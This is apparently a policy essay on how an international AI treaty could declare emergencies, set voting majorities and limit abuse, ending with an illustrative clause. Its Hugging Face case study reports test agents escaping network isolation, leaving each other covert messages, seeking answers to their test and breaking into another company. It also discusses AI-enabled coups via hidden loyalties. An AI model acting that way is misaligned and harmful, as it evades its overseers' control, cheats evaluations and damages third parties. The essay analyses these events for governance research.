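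Two members can also bargain very badly. In a larger group under majority rule, the others can replace a member who asks for too much, but the United States and China would have nobody else to turn to. *The Costs of Decision-Making* suggests breaking a large decision into small ones, so that each side gains less by holding out. A two-week pause, for example, is easier to accept than a permanent cut in the training limit. But each renewal gives both members another chance to veto. If each member had a 2 per cent chance of objecting each time, a two-member council would approve ten decisions in a row only about 67 per cent of the time.

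Governments can also write the agreement before the crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues set out three conditions in their paper for Chatham House, a London research institute. Governments should settle the main duties, the wording and the general approach to compliance in advance. The text should consist of separate parts, so that governments can choose those that fit the crisis. Governments should also be able to use existing bodies to monitor or enforce the agreement.

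The paper cites the Kigali Amendment as an example, for which a US-led draft was ready years before governments agreed to it. Having a draft could not make governments willing to act, but it saved time once they were. Chatham House accepts that using a prepared text would still depend on political will at the time.

It also suggests that governments could leave difficult questions about enforcement, sovereignty and who bears the costs until the approval stage. This would make a draft easier to produce, but a holdout would want to bargain over these questions, so postponing them would move much of the negotiation into the emergency.

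A crisis may not produce the missing agreement either. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that Covid-19 was urgent and global, yet governments argued about its origins and competed for vaccines. They expect cooperation to be more likely when a crisis harms all the major powers equally, its cause is clear and suitable institutions already exist. An AI incident could easily fail to meet the first two conditions. If an American model damaged Chinese infrastructure, the harm would be unequal and Beijing might doubt that it was an accident.

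Prepared agreements would save the most time if parliaments approved them in advance as dormant protocols, so that each government only had to send a notice to activate the protocol for its own country. Provisional application could save time in a similar way where domestic law allows it. In the five-state example, a lower training limit could bind A, B, C and D within a day. But the protocol would not stop a dangerous run in E. Only an emergency clause that E had already accepted could require E to stop it.

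## Declaring an AI emergency and carrying out the decision

Five steps must succeed before an emergency order can stop anything. Someone notices a warning sign, experts turn it into evidence, an official declares an emergency, a council makes a binding decision, and a national government makes the developer obey. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all five succeed only about 59 per cent of the time.

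Two events in the summer of 2026 tested opposite ends of this chain. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets, after OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models the same day, although the company had received no written evidence of the danger.

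### What should set off an emergency

The legal scholar Jon Truby wants a UN-backed plan with clear warning signs, crisis triggers and shutdown measures, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*. A treaty could tie the crisis trigger to something measurable or leave it to an expert body's judgement.

Computing power is a crude guide to danger, though it is the easiest thing to measure and inspectors can estimate it before a training run ends. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal OpenAI research prototype of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. An emergency trigger based on computing power would have treated the two models alike, even though OpenAI had trained the prototype to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents.

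Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but their results depend on the set-up. After the attack, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during a test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public product. A developer close to a trigger would have good reason to argue for testing with the product's set-up, while an inspector would want to test without it to see what the model might do if someone removed its safeguards.

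A confirmed incident is the hardest trigger to dispute, but it comes after some harm has happened. Waiting for one may be acceptable if the first incident is small, but it is no use against a model whose first serious failure is irreversible.

Experts can combine several weak signs and recognise a danger that no negotiator thought to list. They can also be slow or cautious, and governments may pressure them. A reasonable compromise is to require a meeting when measurable signs appear, but let the experts decide whether to declare an emergency. For example, a failed capability test might require a panel to meet within 24 hours without requiring it to make a declaration.

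### How the WHO declares an emergency

The WHO already works roughly this way, under the regulations that governments rewrote after SARS. A government has 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak. It considers whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it is likely to spread abroad, and whether it is likely to lead to travel and trade restrictions. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. The WHO can also ask the government to verify reports from other sources.

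The Director-General then decides whether the outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General must consult the affected government and an emergency committee of experts, but neither has a veto. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it.

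The 2024 amendments to the regulations added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". They took effect in September 2025 for most states, although the United States rejected them. To declare a pandemic emergency, the Director-General must find that a communicable disease already qualifies as an ordinary emergency and also meets four further conditions:

- It has spread widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
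- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and stronger international action, involving the whole of government and society.

The words "high risk" let the Director-General act before hospitals are full. This test is easier to meet than the plea of necessity, and an AI treaty could use similar wording.

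Neither level allows the WHO to order anything. A declaration lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations, which governments can ignore and which lapse after three months unless renewed. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the response to Covid-19, concluded in 2021 that many governments lost February 2020 by waiting to see what would happen after the WHO's declaration.

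Two levels of emergency would suit AI too. The lower one could require developers to hand over records and admit inspectors, and only the higher one could allow officials to stop a training run. Officials would then have an option between doing nothing and ordering a shutdown.

The reporting stage of the WHO system is harder to copy. Governments usually run or supervise the hospitals and laboratories that detect an outbreak. But an AI company can detect a failure inside its own network without any official hearing of it, so the duty to report has to extend to the company.

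### How sure the council must be

There is a simple rule for deciding when to act on uncertain evidence. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, C the cost of a false alarm, and L the loss avoided by acting in a real emergency, after subtracting the cost of the action itself. Acting risks an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and doing nothing risks an expected loss of pL. Acting is better when

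pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + L).

Suppose stopping a safe training run costs $1 billion and stopping a dangerous one saves $19 billion. The threshold for stopping a run is then a 5 per cent chance that it is dangerous. A council that acted only on cases at exactly 5 per cent would be wrong 19 times out of 20 even while applying the rule correctly. Governments would need to understand this before the first false alarm.

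A model that tests positive may still be unlikely to be dangerous. If one training run in 1,000 produces a dangerous model, and a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but also flags 5 per cent of safe ones, then in 100,000 runs it would flag 90 dangerous models and 4,995 safe ones. A flagged model would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is too low for the 5 per cent rule. A second positive result from an equally good test would raise the chance to about 24 per cent, but only if the two tests don't make the same mistakes.

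The rule also assumes that the action works. If only half the relevant developers obey, L might fall to $9.5 billion, which would raise the threshold to about 9.5 per cent. A council therefore needs stronger evidence to act when it expects less compliance.

A more serious problem is that repeated false alarms could make governments less willing to obey later orders. Suppose a council receives 20 separate alerts in a year, each with a 6 per cent chance of being real. If it followed the rule and acted on all of them, it would expect 1.2 real emergencies and 18.8 false alarms, saving $22.8 billion at a cost of $18.8 billion. But this assumes that governments obey the twentieth order as readily as the first. If each false alarm reduces the benefit of later orders by a tenth, then after seven false alarms L falls to about $9.1 billion and the threshold rises to almost 10 per cent, so a 6 per cent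 alert would no longer justify an order. A hostile state or a rival company could deliberately weaken the system by triggering many alerts that each barely pass the threshold.

L is also mostly guesswork for frontier AI. Suppose the experts' best estimate is still $19 billion, but they allow a 1 per cent chance that the true figure is $10 trillion. That speculative figure raises expected L to about $119 billion and cuts the threshold to 0.8 per cent, about a sixth of its previous level. Including human extinction in L can bring the threshold almost to zero and justify nearly any order. A developer can similarly inflate C by claiming that a pause would give another country a decisive lead.

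The estimate of p often comes from people with something to gain. A competitor might probe a model for months and report only the worst result, while the developer has the best information and a strong reason to understate the risk. A council should at least find out how many attempts the informant made and ask an independent laboratory to repeat the finding. It would also help to agree on rough values of C and L for each type of measure before anyone knows whose model will be involved.

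I would treat the formula as a check on the council's reasoning more than as a trigger in its own right.

### The Hugging Face attack

The attack grew out of a safety test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off to measure the model's full ability. It had cut the agents off from the internet but let them fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. The agents broke through Artifactory, used it to leave each other messages, and looked for answers to the test on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the following sequence.

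| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a training run reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | OpenAI responders, who traced it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
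| 5 July | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI; it told Artifactory's maker about the flaw on 6 July and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, but not that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
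| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and stopped the test | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

A compute trigger would not have helped, because the model's size did not change during those weeks. A capability trigger could not have applied until there were results from the test that went wrong. An incident trigger could have worked no earlier than 16 July, three days after the break-in ended. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and reported it to law enforcement. But for four more days, a council would not have known which developer to give an order to.

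Nor could a council have voted fast enough to limit the damage. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, about half the time that the September 2025 draft sets aside for seeking consensus. The emergency clauses in both drafts would not have helped either, because they do not cover the testing of a model that already exists. (The ordinary ban in the November draft might well have prevented the model from existing.)

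An expert body would have had its best chance to act between 26 May and 7 July, if anyone had told it what OpenAI's staff had seen. After the discovery on 5 July, keeping the cyber tests off for another two weeks would have done little harm. If that harm were a hundredth of the harm from another escape, a 1 per cent chance of an escape would have justified the delay. This is easier to see in hindsight, because OpenAI had fixed the known flaws and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance. But anyone at OpenAI or a national regulator with the facts and the power to stop the test could have made the decision without an international authority.

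It is unclear whether OpenAI was legally required to report the breach to anyone. California, New York and Illinois have laws on reporting critical safety incidents, but LawAI, a research institute, finds it far from clear that the breach triggered them. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out that policymakers depend on voluntary disclosure to learn about the attack. OpenAI commissioned an outside review from METR and Redwood Research but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June.

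An international emergency power would therefore have helped most by requiring reporting and inspection. It might also have sped up the clean-up. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July but did not stop all training and use of the research model until 25 July, and it found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. A shutdown order on 20 July could have covered the test and both models. But both companies are American, so the US government could have issued that order itself. The case for an international power would be stronger if the agents had broken into a hospital network in a country with no authority over OpenAI.

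### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government had already shown in June how quickly it could act. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials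 had described their evidence only verbally.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited that risk in the letter.

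Both grounds were weak. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to a Canadian and a Russian. The order also treated sending prompts to a model as an export, although Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly objects that a user sees the model's answers but never its weights or code. The government's best reply is probably that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers.

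The order applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Commerce what evidence it had used and what would persuade it to lift the restriction, in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on their legality.

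On 26 June, Commerce exempted a list of approved organisations from the Mythos restriction. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Users got access back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique that had prompted the order.

That technique came from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic benefits from this conclusion, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable avoided very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. Under the error rule, if L was a tenth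 of C, the government needed to be about 91 per cent sure before acting.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the government had assessed the risk itself (S&P Global, 2026). He said another part of the Commerce Department had done that work. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the June actions as creating a de facto licensing scheme and calls for a clearly defined procedure for pausing a model.

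The episode is good evidence that a government can make a US company withdraw a model worldwide within hours, but weaker evidence that it could enforce a treaty order. Anthropic chose to comply despite the order's doubtful legal basis, and another company might have gone straight to court. The order also dealt with access to a finished model, and an export control on foreigners would not stop American staff from continuing a training run in an American data centre.

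### Making an international order enforceable at home

A council's decision can bind the United States internationally and still have no force in an American court. The leading example is *NRDC v. EPA*, which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2006. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had set conditions under which the United States could keep using some methyl bromide, an ozone-damaging pesticide, after its general phase-out. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had authorised more new production and use than those conditions allowed.

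The court held that it could not enforce the parties' decision. It reasoned that agreements reached after a treaty's ratification are "not the law of the land" unless Congress acts, and that other countries must pursue them through negotiation. The judges also wanted to avoid a constitutional problem. If such decisions automatically became federal law, Congress would have handed part of its lawmaking power to an international body.

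If an AI council lowered the training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP and an American developer refused to comply, the council's decision alone would not be enforceable in a US court under the reasoning in *NRDC*. The president might not be able to make it enforceable either. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not binding domestic law, and that President George W. Bush could not make it so by memorandum.

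The government would need an existing statute that covered the order. In an older survey of such powers, LawAI considers the Defense Production Act one of the more promising. The act purports to let the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In theory, the government could use it to reserve chips for licensed developers or tell other companies to put different work first. But no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and LawAI thinks the government is unlikely to use it so aggressively. A developer could also argue that a law about production does not authorise the government to ban it.

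It would be safer for Congress to pass an implementing law when the United States joined the treaty. The Clean Air Act offers a model, since it requires the EPA to speed up its controls if the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopt a faster schedule. An AI statute could similarly require the Commerce Department to enforce a lower training limit within a day of the council's decision. The statute should probably list the permitted measures and set a minimum for the limit, so that Congress rather than the council made the main policy choice. Congress could reduce the constitutional risk further by letting the Commerce Secretary reject an order, but that would restore the US veto that the emergency clause was meant to remove.

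China's formal procedure for changing a treaty is not obviously faster. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, while the State Council, China's cabinet, approves many of the others. Under a 1990 law, an amendment goes through much the same procedure as the original treaty. The Standing Committee normally meets about every two months, so an urgent amendment that needed its approval might have to wait or require a special session.

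If China had already ratified an emergency clause, an order under it should not have to be approved again as an amendment. Officials would still need a way to apply the order at home, because China's constitution does not settle the general status of treaties in domestic law. In practice, ministries could probably instruct a company directly, and Chinese courts would be unlikely to obstruct an order that the leadership supported. It is less certain that the leadership would support it. If the United States refused to carry out an order, a lawsuit or a hearing in Congress might make that public, but other governments might need inspectors inside a Chinese data centre to find out that a training run had continued there.

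## Limits that could prevent abuse

An emergency clause that permits only a few listed measures and makes each expire quickly would block most of the obvious abuses, though it would usually delay the response by hours or days. It would be less effective against a government that uses an emergency declaration to seize power at home, and would do very little against a major power that ignores the clause. Experience with national constitutions suggests that limiting emergency powers matters more than making an emergency hard to declare, although that evidence has serious gaps.

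### How someone could abuse the power

Suppose American developers have just finished several training runs of 5 × 10^23 FLOP and Chinese developers are halfway through runs of the same size. An emergency cut in the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would bind both countries, but it would stop only the Chinese runs. Even if the danger that prompted the cut were real, the United States could gain this advantage just by influencing the timing of the cut.

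Officials could also keep a measure in place after the reason for it has gone, even without a sinister motive. An official who ends a measure will take the blame if something then goes wrong, while one who keeps renewing it risks very little.

A company could supply alarming evidence about a competitor. Amazon, whose researchers found the technique that led the US government to restrict Fable 5, sells AI models of its own. Nothing suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith, and as a large investor in Anthropic it had a reason not to harm the company. But a rival without that stake could supply such evidence in order to harm a competitor. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen argue that international bodies lack the institutional checks and critical public that constrain emergency government in a democracy. They also argue that transparency would make it harder for special interests to capture these bodies.

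Finally, a government could use the declaration to seize power at home. Soon after becoming president of the Dominican Republic in 1930, Rafael Trujillo used a hurricane as a pretext to impose martial law and emergency taxes, and he ruled for three decades. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, declared an emergency, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and, while the emergency was in force, won a referendum that expanded his powers.

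AI could make it easier to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that these people can refuse. AI systems able to do their jobs would weaken that check. A leader could openly build systems that obey only him, someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others rely on, or a small group could get exclusive access to the most capable models. An emergency order that stopped private developers but left the government's own project running would help create this kind of exclusive access. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the risk is smaller than on the current path.

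### What human rights law already requires

Governments have agreed on limits to emergency powers before. Article 4 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend some of its duties during a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The state must officially proclaim the emergency, suspend duties only as far as the situation strictly requires, and immediately tell the other parties which provisions it has suspended and why. A few protections always remain in force, including the right to life and the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive criminal punishment.

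The Siracusa Principles, which legal experts drew up in 1984, explain how to apply these rules. They aren't binding, but lawyers often cite them. Under the principles, a government must assess the necessity of each measure separately, and a suspension isn't strictly necessary if ordinary powers would be enough. A measure's severity, duration and geographic reach must be in proportion to the emergency. The legislature should review the need for it promptly and periodically, and anyone who thinks a measure was unnecessary should have an effective remedy.

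In an AI treaty, the necessity test would require the Director-General to explain why an emergency cut to the FLOP limit was needed if inspectors could pause the same runs under their ordinary powers. The ban on retroactive punishment would also protect a researcher who had completed a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP the day before the limit fell to 10^23.

The Siracusa Principles fit AI less well on timing. They require an actual, clear, present or imminent danger, and reject measures based merely on an "apprehension of potential danger". A training limit is meant to stop a dangerous model from existing, so the danger is nearly always potential when the council has to decide. Copying the Siracusa test would probably rule out most of the cases the clause is for. Negotiators could keep the other requirements and lower this one, for example to substantial evidence that waiting for the ordinary procedure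 would create a serious risk.

The Covenant also protects individuals, not companies or states. Its emergency article bars discrimination based solely on race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin, but not nationality, so it would offer little help to a Chinese laboratory singled out by an order. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

### Rising majorities

In 2004, Bruce Ackerman proposed that each renewal of an emergency should need a larger majority than the last. At the time, Israel had been under a declared emergency for more than half a century, and a simple majority in its parliament could renew it each year. Poland, at the other extreme, let its president declare an emergency for 90 days and let parliament extend it only once, by 60 days. Ackerman objected that a real emergency might last longer than 150 days, and that the government would then be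 tempted to break the law.

Under Ackerman's scheme, the executive could act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature wasn't sitting. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. Each two-month extension after that would need 60 per cent, then 70, then 80. On a council of fifteen, the four thresholds would be 8, 9, 11 and 12 votes.

| Stage | Share required | Votes needed | Members who can end it by withholding their votes |
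|---|---|---|---|
| First two or three months | Majority | 8 | 8 |
| Next two months | 60% | 9 | 7 |
| Next two months | 70% | 11 | 5 |
| Each two months after that | 80% | 12 | 4 |

Ackerman expects the rising majority needed to extend an emergency to affect behaviour before anyone loses a vote. An executive that will soon need its opponents' support has a reason to use its powers carefully. Legislators who would not dare to oppose an emergency in the first week can vote for it twice and then vote against extending it again.

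He also deals with reissue, which neither draft AI treaty does. After an emergency ends, the majority needed to declare a new one comes down by the same steps. If the last renewal needed 80 per cent, a new declaration also needs 80 per cent at first, then 70 per cent after two months. A bare majority therefore can't let a measure lapse and declare it again the next day. However, a declaration about a new and unrelated danger would need the same high majority. A treaty could apply the rule only to orders based on the same facts, though lawyers would then argue about whether the facts were the same.

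The rising majorities needed to extend an emergency also have to be high enough that one party cannot reach them alone. South Africa's constitution has a simple version of this rule, in which later extensions need 60 per cent of the National Assembly. But in 1999 the governing party won 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 per cent, so it could have renewed an emergency on its own. On a two-member council, rising majorities would make no difference, because even a simple majority requires both members.

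Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubt that Ackerman's repeated votes would encourage dissent as intended. Using Cass Sunstein's research on group decisions, they argue that people often hide their doubts when most others seem to agree, and that like-minded groups tend to become more extreme. Repeated votes might therefore draw undecided legislators into the majority. They admit that nobody can know this in advance, and Ackerman replies that such research suits juries better than legislatures. It probably applies even less to an international council, where delegates usually vote on instructions from their governments and pressure from powerful allies would be a bigger concern.

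They also think having an emergency procedure creates pressure to use it. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that the attack was too small to count as an emergency. A Director-General would face similar pressure after the first deaths caused by an AI system, even if a lower training limit would have done nothing to prevent them. Emergency rule could also last a long time in total. If attacks came every five years and each led to a six-month emergency, the country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rule.

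They also complain that Ackerman's scheme is "broad where it needs to be narrow" and too short. They expect steady intelligence work to prevent more attacks than a burst of mass arrests. The Hugging Face attack supports the same view for AI, since routine reporting would have been more useful than a sudden power to halt training.

Ackerman's rising majorities, which require a larger vote each time an emergency measure is renewed, rely on public fear fading, as it usually does after a terrorist attack. But six months after a more efficient AI training method is discovered, more people will know about it, and the case for a lower limit on training compute may be stronger. Rising majorities therefore suit AI only if the parties can adopt a lasting limit by the ordinary procedure before the emergency limit fails to win renewal.

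### Limiting what an order can do

Tribe and Gudridge point out that Ackerman leaves it unclear what the emergency powers would be. If a legislature lists them in advance, it may include powers that a particular crisis doesn't require and omit some that it does. If it waits, it has to weigh security against liberty when fear is greatest. A treaty can avoid part of this problem with a closed list of measures from which the council chooses the least severe that would work.

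A closed list of emergency powers is the best protection against officials who stretch their mandate, and it makes it harder for a government to use the emergency to justify unrelated measures at home. It doesn't slow the response to a crisis. However, the list may omit a power that turns out to be needed, and officials can evade it by stretching definitions. For example, an official with power to pause "training" might claim that the word covers any use of a model whose answers could later train another one.

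The treaty should also let emergency orders tighten limits but never loosen them. This stops a government from using a crisis as a pretext to get a higher limit for a favoured laboratory, and it adds no delay. The drawback is that a defensive project couldn't get an emergency exception either.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for US law from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes a similar rule under which federal safety standards could rise but never fall below a level already set. The regulator could still relax technical requirements if safety science improved, provided that the public was no less safe. That exception is sensible, but a developer looking for a way round the rule would try to use it. If a treaty allowed only listed numbers to change in an emergency, and in only one direction, it would avoid disputes over whether a change made the public less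 safe.

Equal application is meant to stop a country from freezing a rival's work. Setting the same limit for everyone wouldn't prevent this in the case of the half-finished Chinese runs. A better rule would also ban further training of any existing model that had already exceeded the new limit. American developers could still sell their finished models, but they couldn't train them further while their rivals waited. The order should also cover government and military projects, since exempting them would leave the concentration of capability that Davidson and his co-authors fear. Governments would be reluctant to admit inspectors to military sites, which is probably where they would cheat.

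### What national constitutions show

The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt have tested how much the wording of emergency provisions matters. They score each country's constitution on six points. Three concern how easy an emergency is to declare (who declares it, who must consent and on what grounds). The other three concern what the executive gains, such as power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media. Between 1985 and 2014, at least 137 countries declared an emergency. Constitutions that made declaring an emergency easier were associated with more declarations after natural disasters, but not after political turmoil.

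Their study of natural disasters covers 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, using up to 1,511 country-year observations. It compares deaths after controlling for the number of people affected, income, population, region and type of government. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, and the power to suspend rights seemed to matter most. The ease of declaring an emergency made no clear difference to deaths overall.

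The two economists think governments misuse broad powers when they should be organising relief. That is plausible, but they found the same pattern whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If using the powers caused the deaths, the effect should presumably be stronger where governments had used them. Countries that write broad powers into their constitutions may instead have weaker public services, in ways the study's controls miss. The finding is still a fair reason to doubt that giving officials more power makes them more effective.

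In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115, about one in seven, as unlawful under the country's own rules. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Unlawful declarations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. They were also more common where a second legislative chamber had to approve the declaration. Among 97 emergencies that followed domestic events, Bjørnskov and colleagues found that unlawful declarations were more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency.

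The result on second chambers complicates the case for adding safeguards. Governments may be tempted to ignore strict procedures. But some of the effect may exist simply because a constitution with more requirements gives a government more ways to break it.

Some patterns changed during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) reports that unlawful emergencies were more likely in democracies during this period. More permissive emergency provisions raised the risk. Surprisingly, so did a better rule of law, possibly because independent courts expose more violations. *This Time is Different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that during the first wave, many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media, and many used executive decrees as a substitute for a formal emergency.

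Decrees are a warning for treaty drafters, because a carefully limited emergency clause is useless if officials can get the same result through another power. Under the November 2025 draft, for example, the technical body could pause a class of training runs with no time limit. None of these studies covers an international body, so they can't show how an AI council would behave. But they do support short lists of powers and grounds, and procedures that officials can realistically follow in a crisis.

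### Making officials answer for their decisions

Personal abuse would be harder if the person who declares an emergency could not also use the emergency power. In Rome, the consul who appointed a dictator could not choose himself, so he had a reason to resist unless the danger was serious. For an AI treaty, an expert panel could declare the emergency and the Director-General could then choose the measure. The two steps might take a day. The separation would fail if the Director-General appointed the panel or if the same few governments controlled both.

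Disclosing the evidence is the main protection against a company with a grudge or a government with a weak case. Ackerman would give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. These committees would have immediate access to every document and decide what to publish. He concedes that requiring larger majorities for each extension makes secrecy more tempting, since the executive could lose votes it needs if embarrassing facts came out. On an AI council, states that voted against an order could choose some of the people who examine the evidence.

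If the emergency is a cheaper training method, the evidence is dangerous to share. Independent experts could repeat the result in a secure facility and tell the Council only how much computing the method saved. They should also report which company supplied the original evidence and what it stood to gain. A government could still classify the important parts, so the Council should be free to treat the case as unproven if it receives only a summary.

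Reviewing an emergency order after it takes effect does not delay the response. Under ARI's blueprint, named senior officials could halt development or recall a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court considered the case, but only for a fixed period. The court could uphold it only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. An AI treaty has no ready-made court, so the parties would have to appoint reviewers in advance. The usual way to evade review is to delay it, because a ruling that comes after the order has expired does little for the developer it stopped.

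To discourage abuse, the treaty could create a fund that all parties pay into in advance. If reviewers find that an emergency order was unjustified, the fund would compensate the developer. This would make careless orders expensive without slowing justified ones. But a developer's main loss may be its lead over a rival, which is hard to value, and a rich country might willingly pay to delay a competitor. A company that knowingly supplied false evidence should have to repay the fund, but liability for honest mistakes would deter the people most likely to report a real danger.

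Erdoğan's referendum is another reason to ban changes to the amendment and emergency clauses while an order is in force. Germany's constitution protects its constitutional court in a similar way during an emergency, and an AI treaty should do the same for its reviewers. But the ban would also prevent the parties from fixing a badly drafted clause during a crisis. They could also evade it by signing a separate agreement or by reading new powers into the existing text.

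### An illustrative clause

The following clause combines these limits for a fifteen-member Council.

1. An independent Panel may declare an emergency by a two-thirds vote, with written reasons, if it finds substantial evidence of a risk of severe international harm that the ordinary procedure would be too slow to prevent.
2. The Director-General may then lower the training limit to no less than 10^22 FLOP, pause a class of training runs, or require records and inspections. The Director-General may take no other measure, and may not raise a limit above its ordinary level.
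3. An order binds all parties and covers government and military projects, runs in progress and further training of models above the new limit. No party may punish conduct that was lawful before the order.
4. An order lapses after 3 days unless eight Council members approve it, after 30 days unless nine renew it, and after 90 days unless twelve renew it. Each later renewal lasts 60 days and needs twelve votes. Eight members may relax or end an order at any time.
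5. For 180 days after an order lapses, the Director-General may issue one with substantially the same effect only if twelve members approve it first.
6. Within 24 hours, the Panel must give the Council its evidence and disclose the commercial interests of whoever supplied it. It may withhold dangerous technical details from the Council but not from the Review Board.
7. The Review Board, appointed before any emergency, may annul an order and award compensation.
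8. While an order is in force, the parties may not amend this article, the amendment procedure, the voting rules, the right to withdraw or the Board's powers.

Suppose that a new method appears to make training ten times more efficient, and that the ordinary limit is 10^24 FLOP.

On day 0, the Panel declares an emergency and the Director-General cuts the limit to 10^23 FLOP. A Chinese training run that has used 3 × 10^23 FLOP has to stop, and the developer saves its progress. American developers that have already finished models at 5 × 10^23 FLOP can't train them further, so they keep their lead but it stops growing.

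On Day 3, the Council votes 10 to 5 for the cut, with China among those opposed. The clause requires votes from eight of the fifteen members, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. If the vote had failed, the developers would have lost three days.

**On day 30**, the cut needs nine votes and still has ten. Independent laboratories have found that the method makes training only about six times more efficient, so a limit of 10^24 divided by six, or about 1.7 × 10^23, would have offset it. The Council raises the limit to that figure. A developer that had to stop a run planned for 1.5 × 10^23 can resume, and it asks the Review Board for compensation. If the order left it with 1,000 idle chips that would each rent for $2 an hour, thirty days would have cost it $1.44 million, not counting any loss of market position.

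On day 90, renewal takes twelve votes, so the ten supporters aren't enough. Unless the parties have adopted a permanent change by then, the old limit of 10^24 returns, even though the new method still exists.

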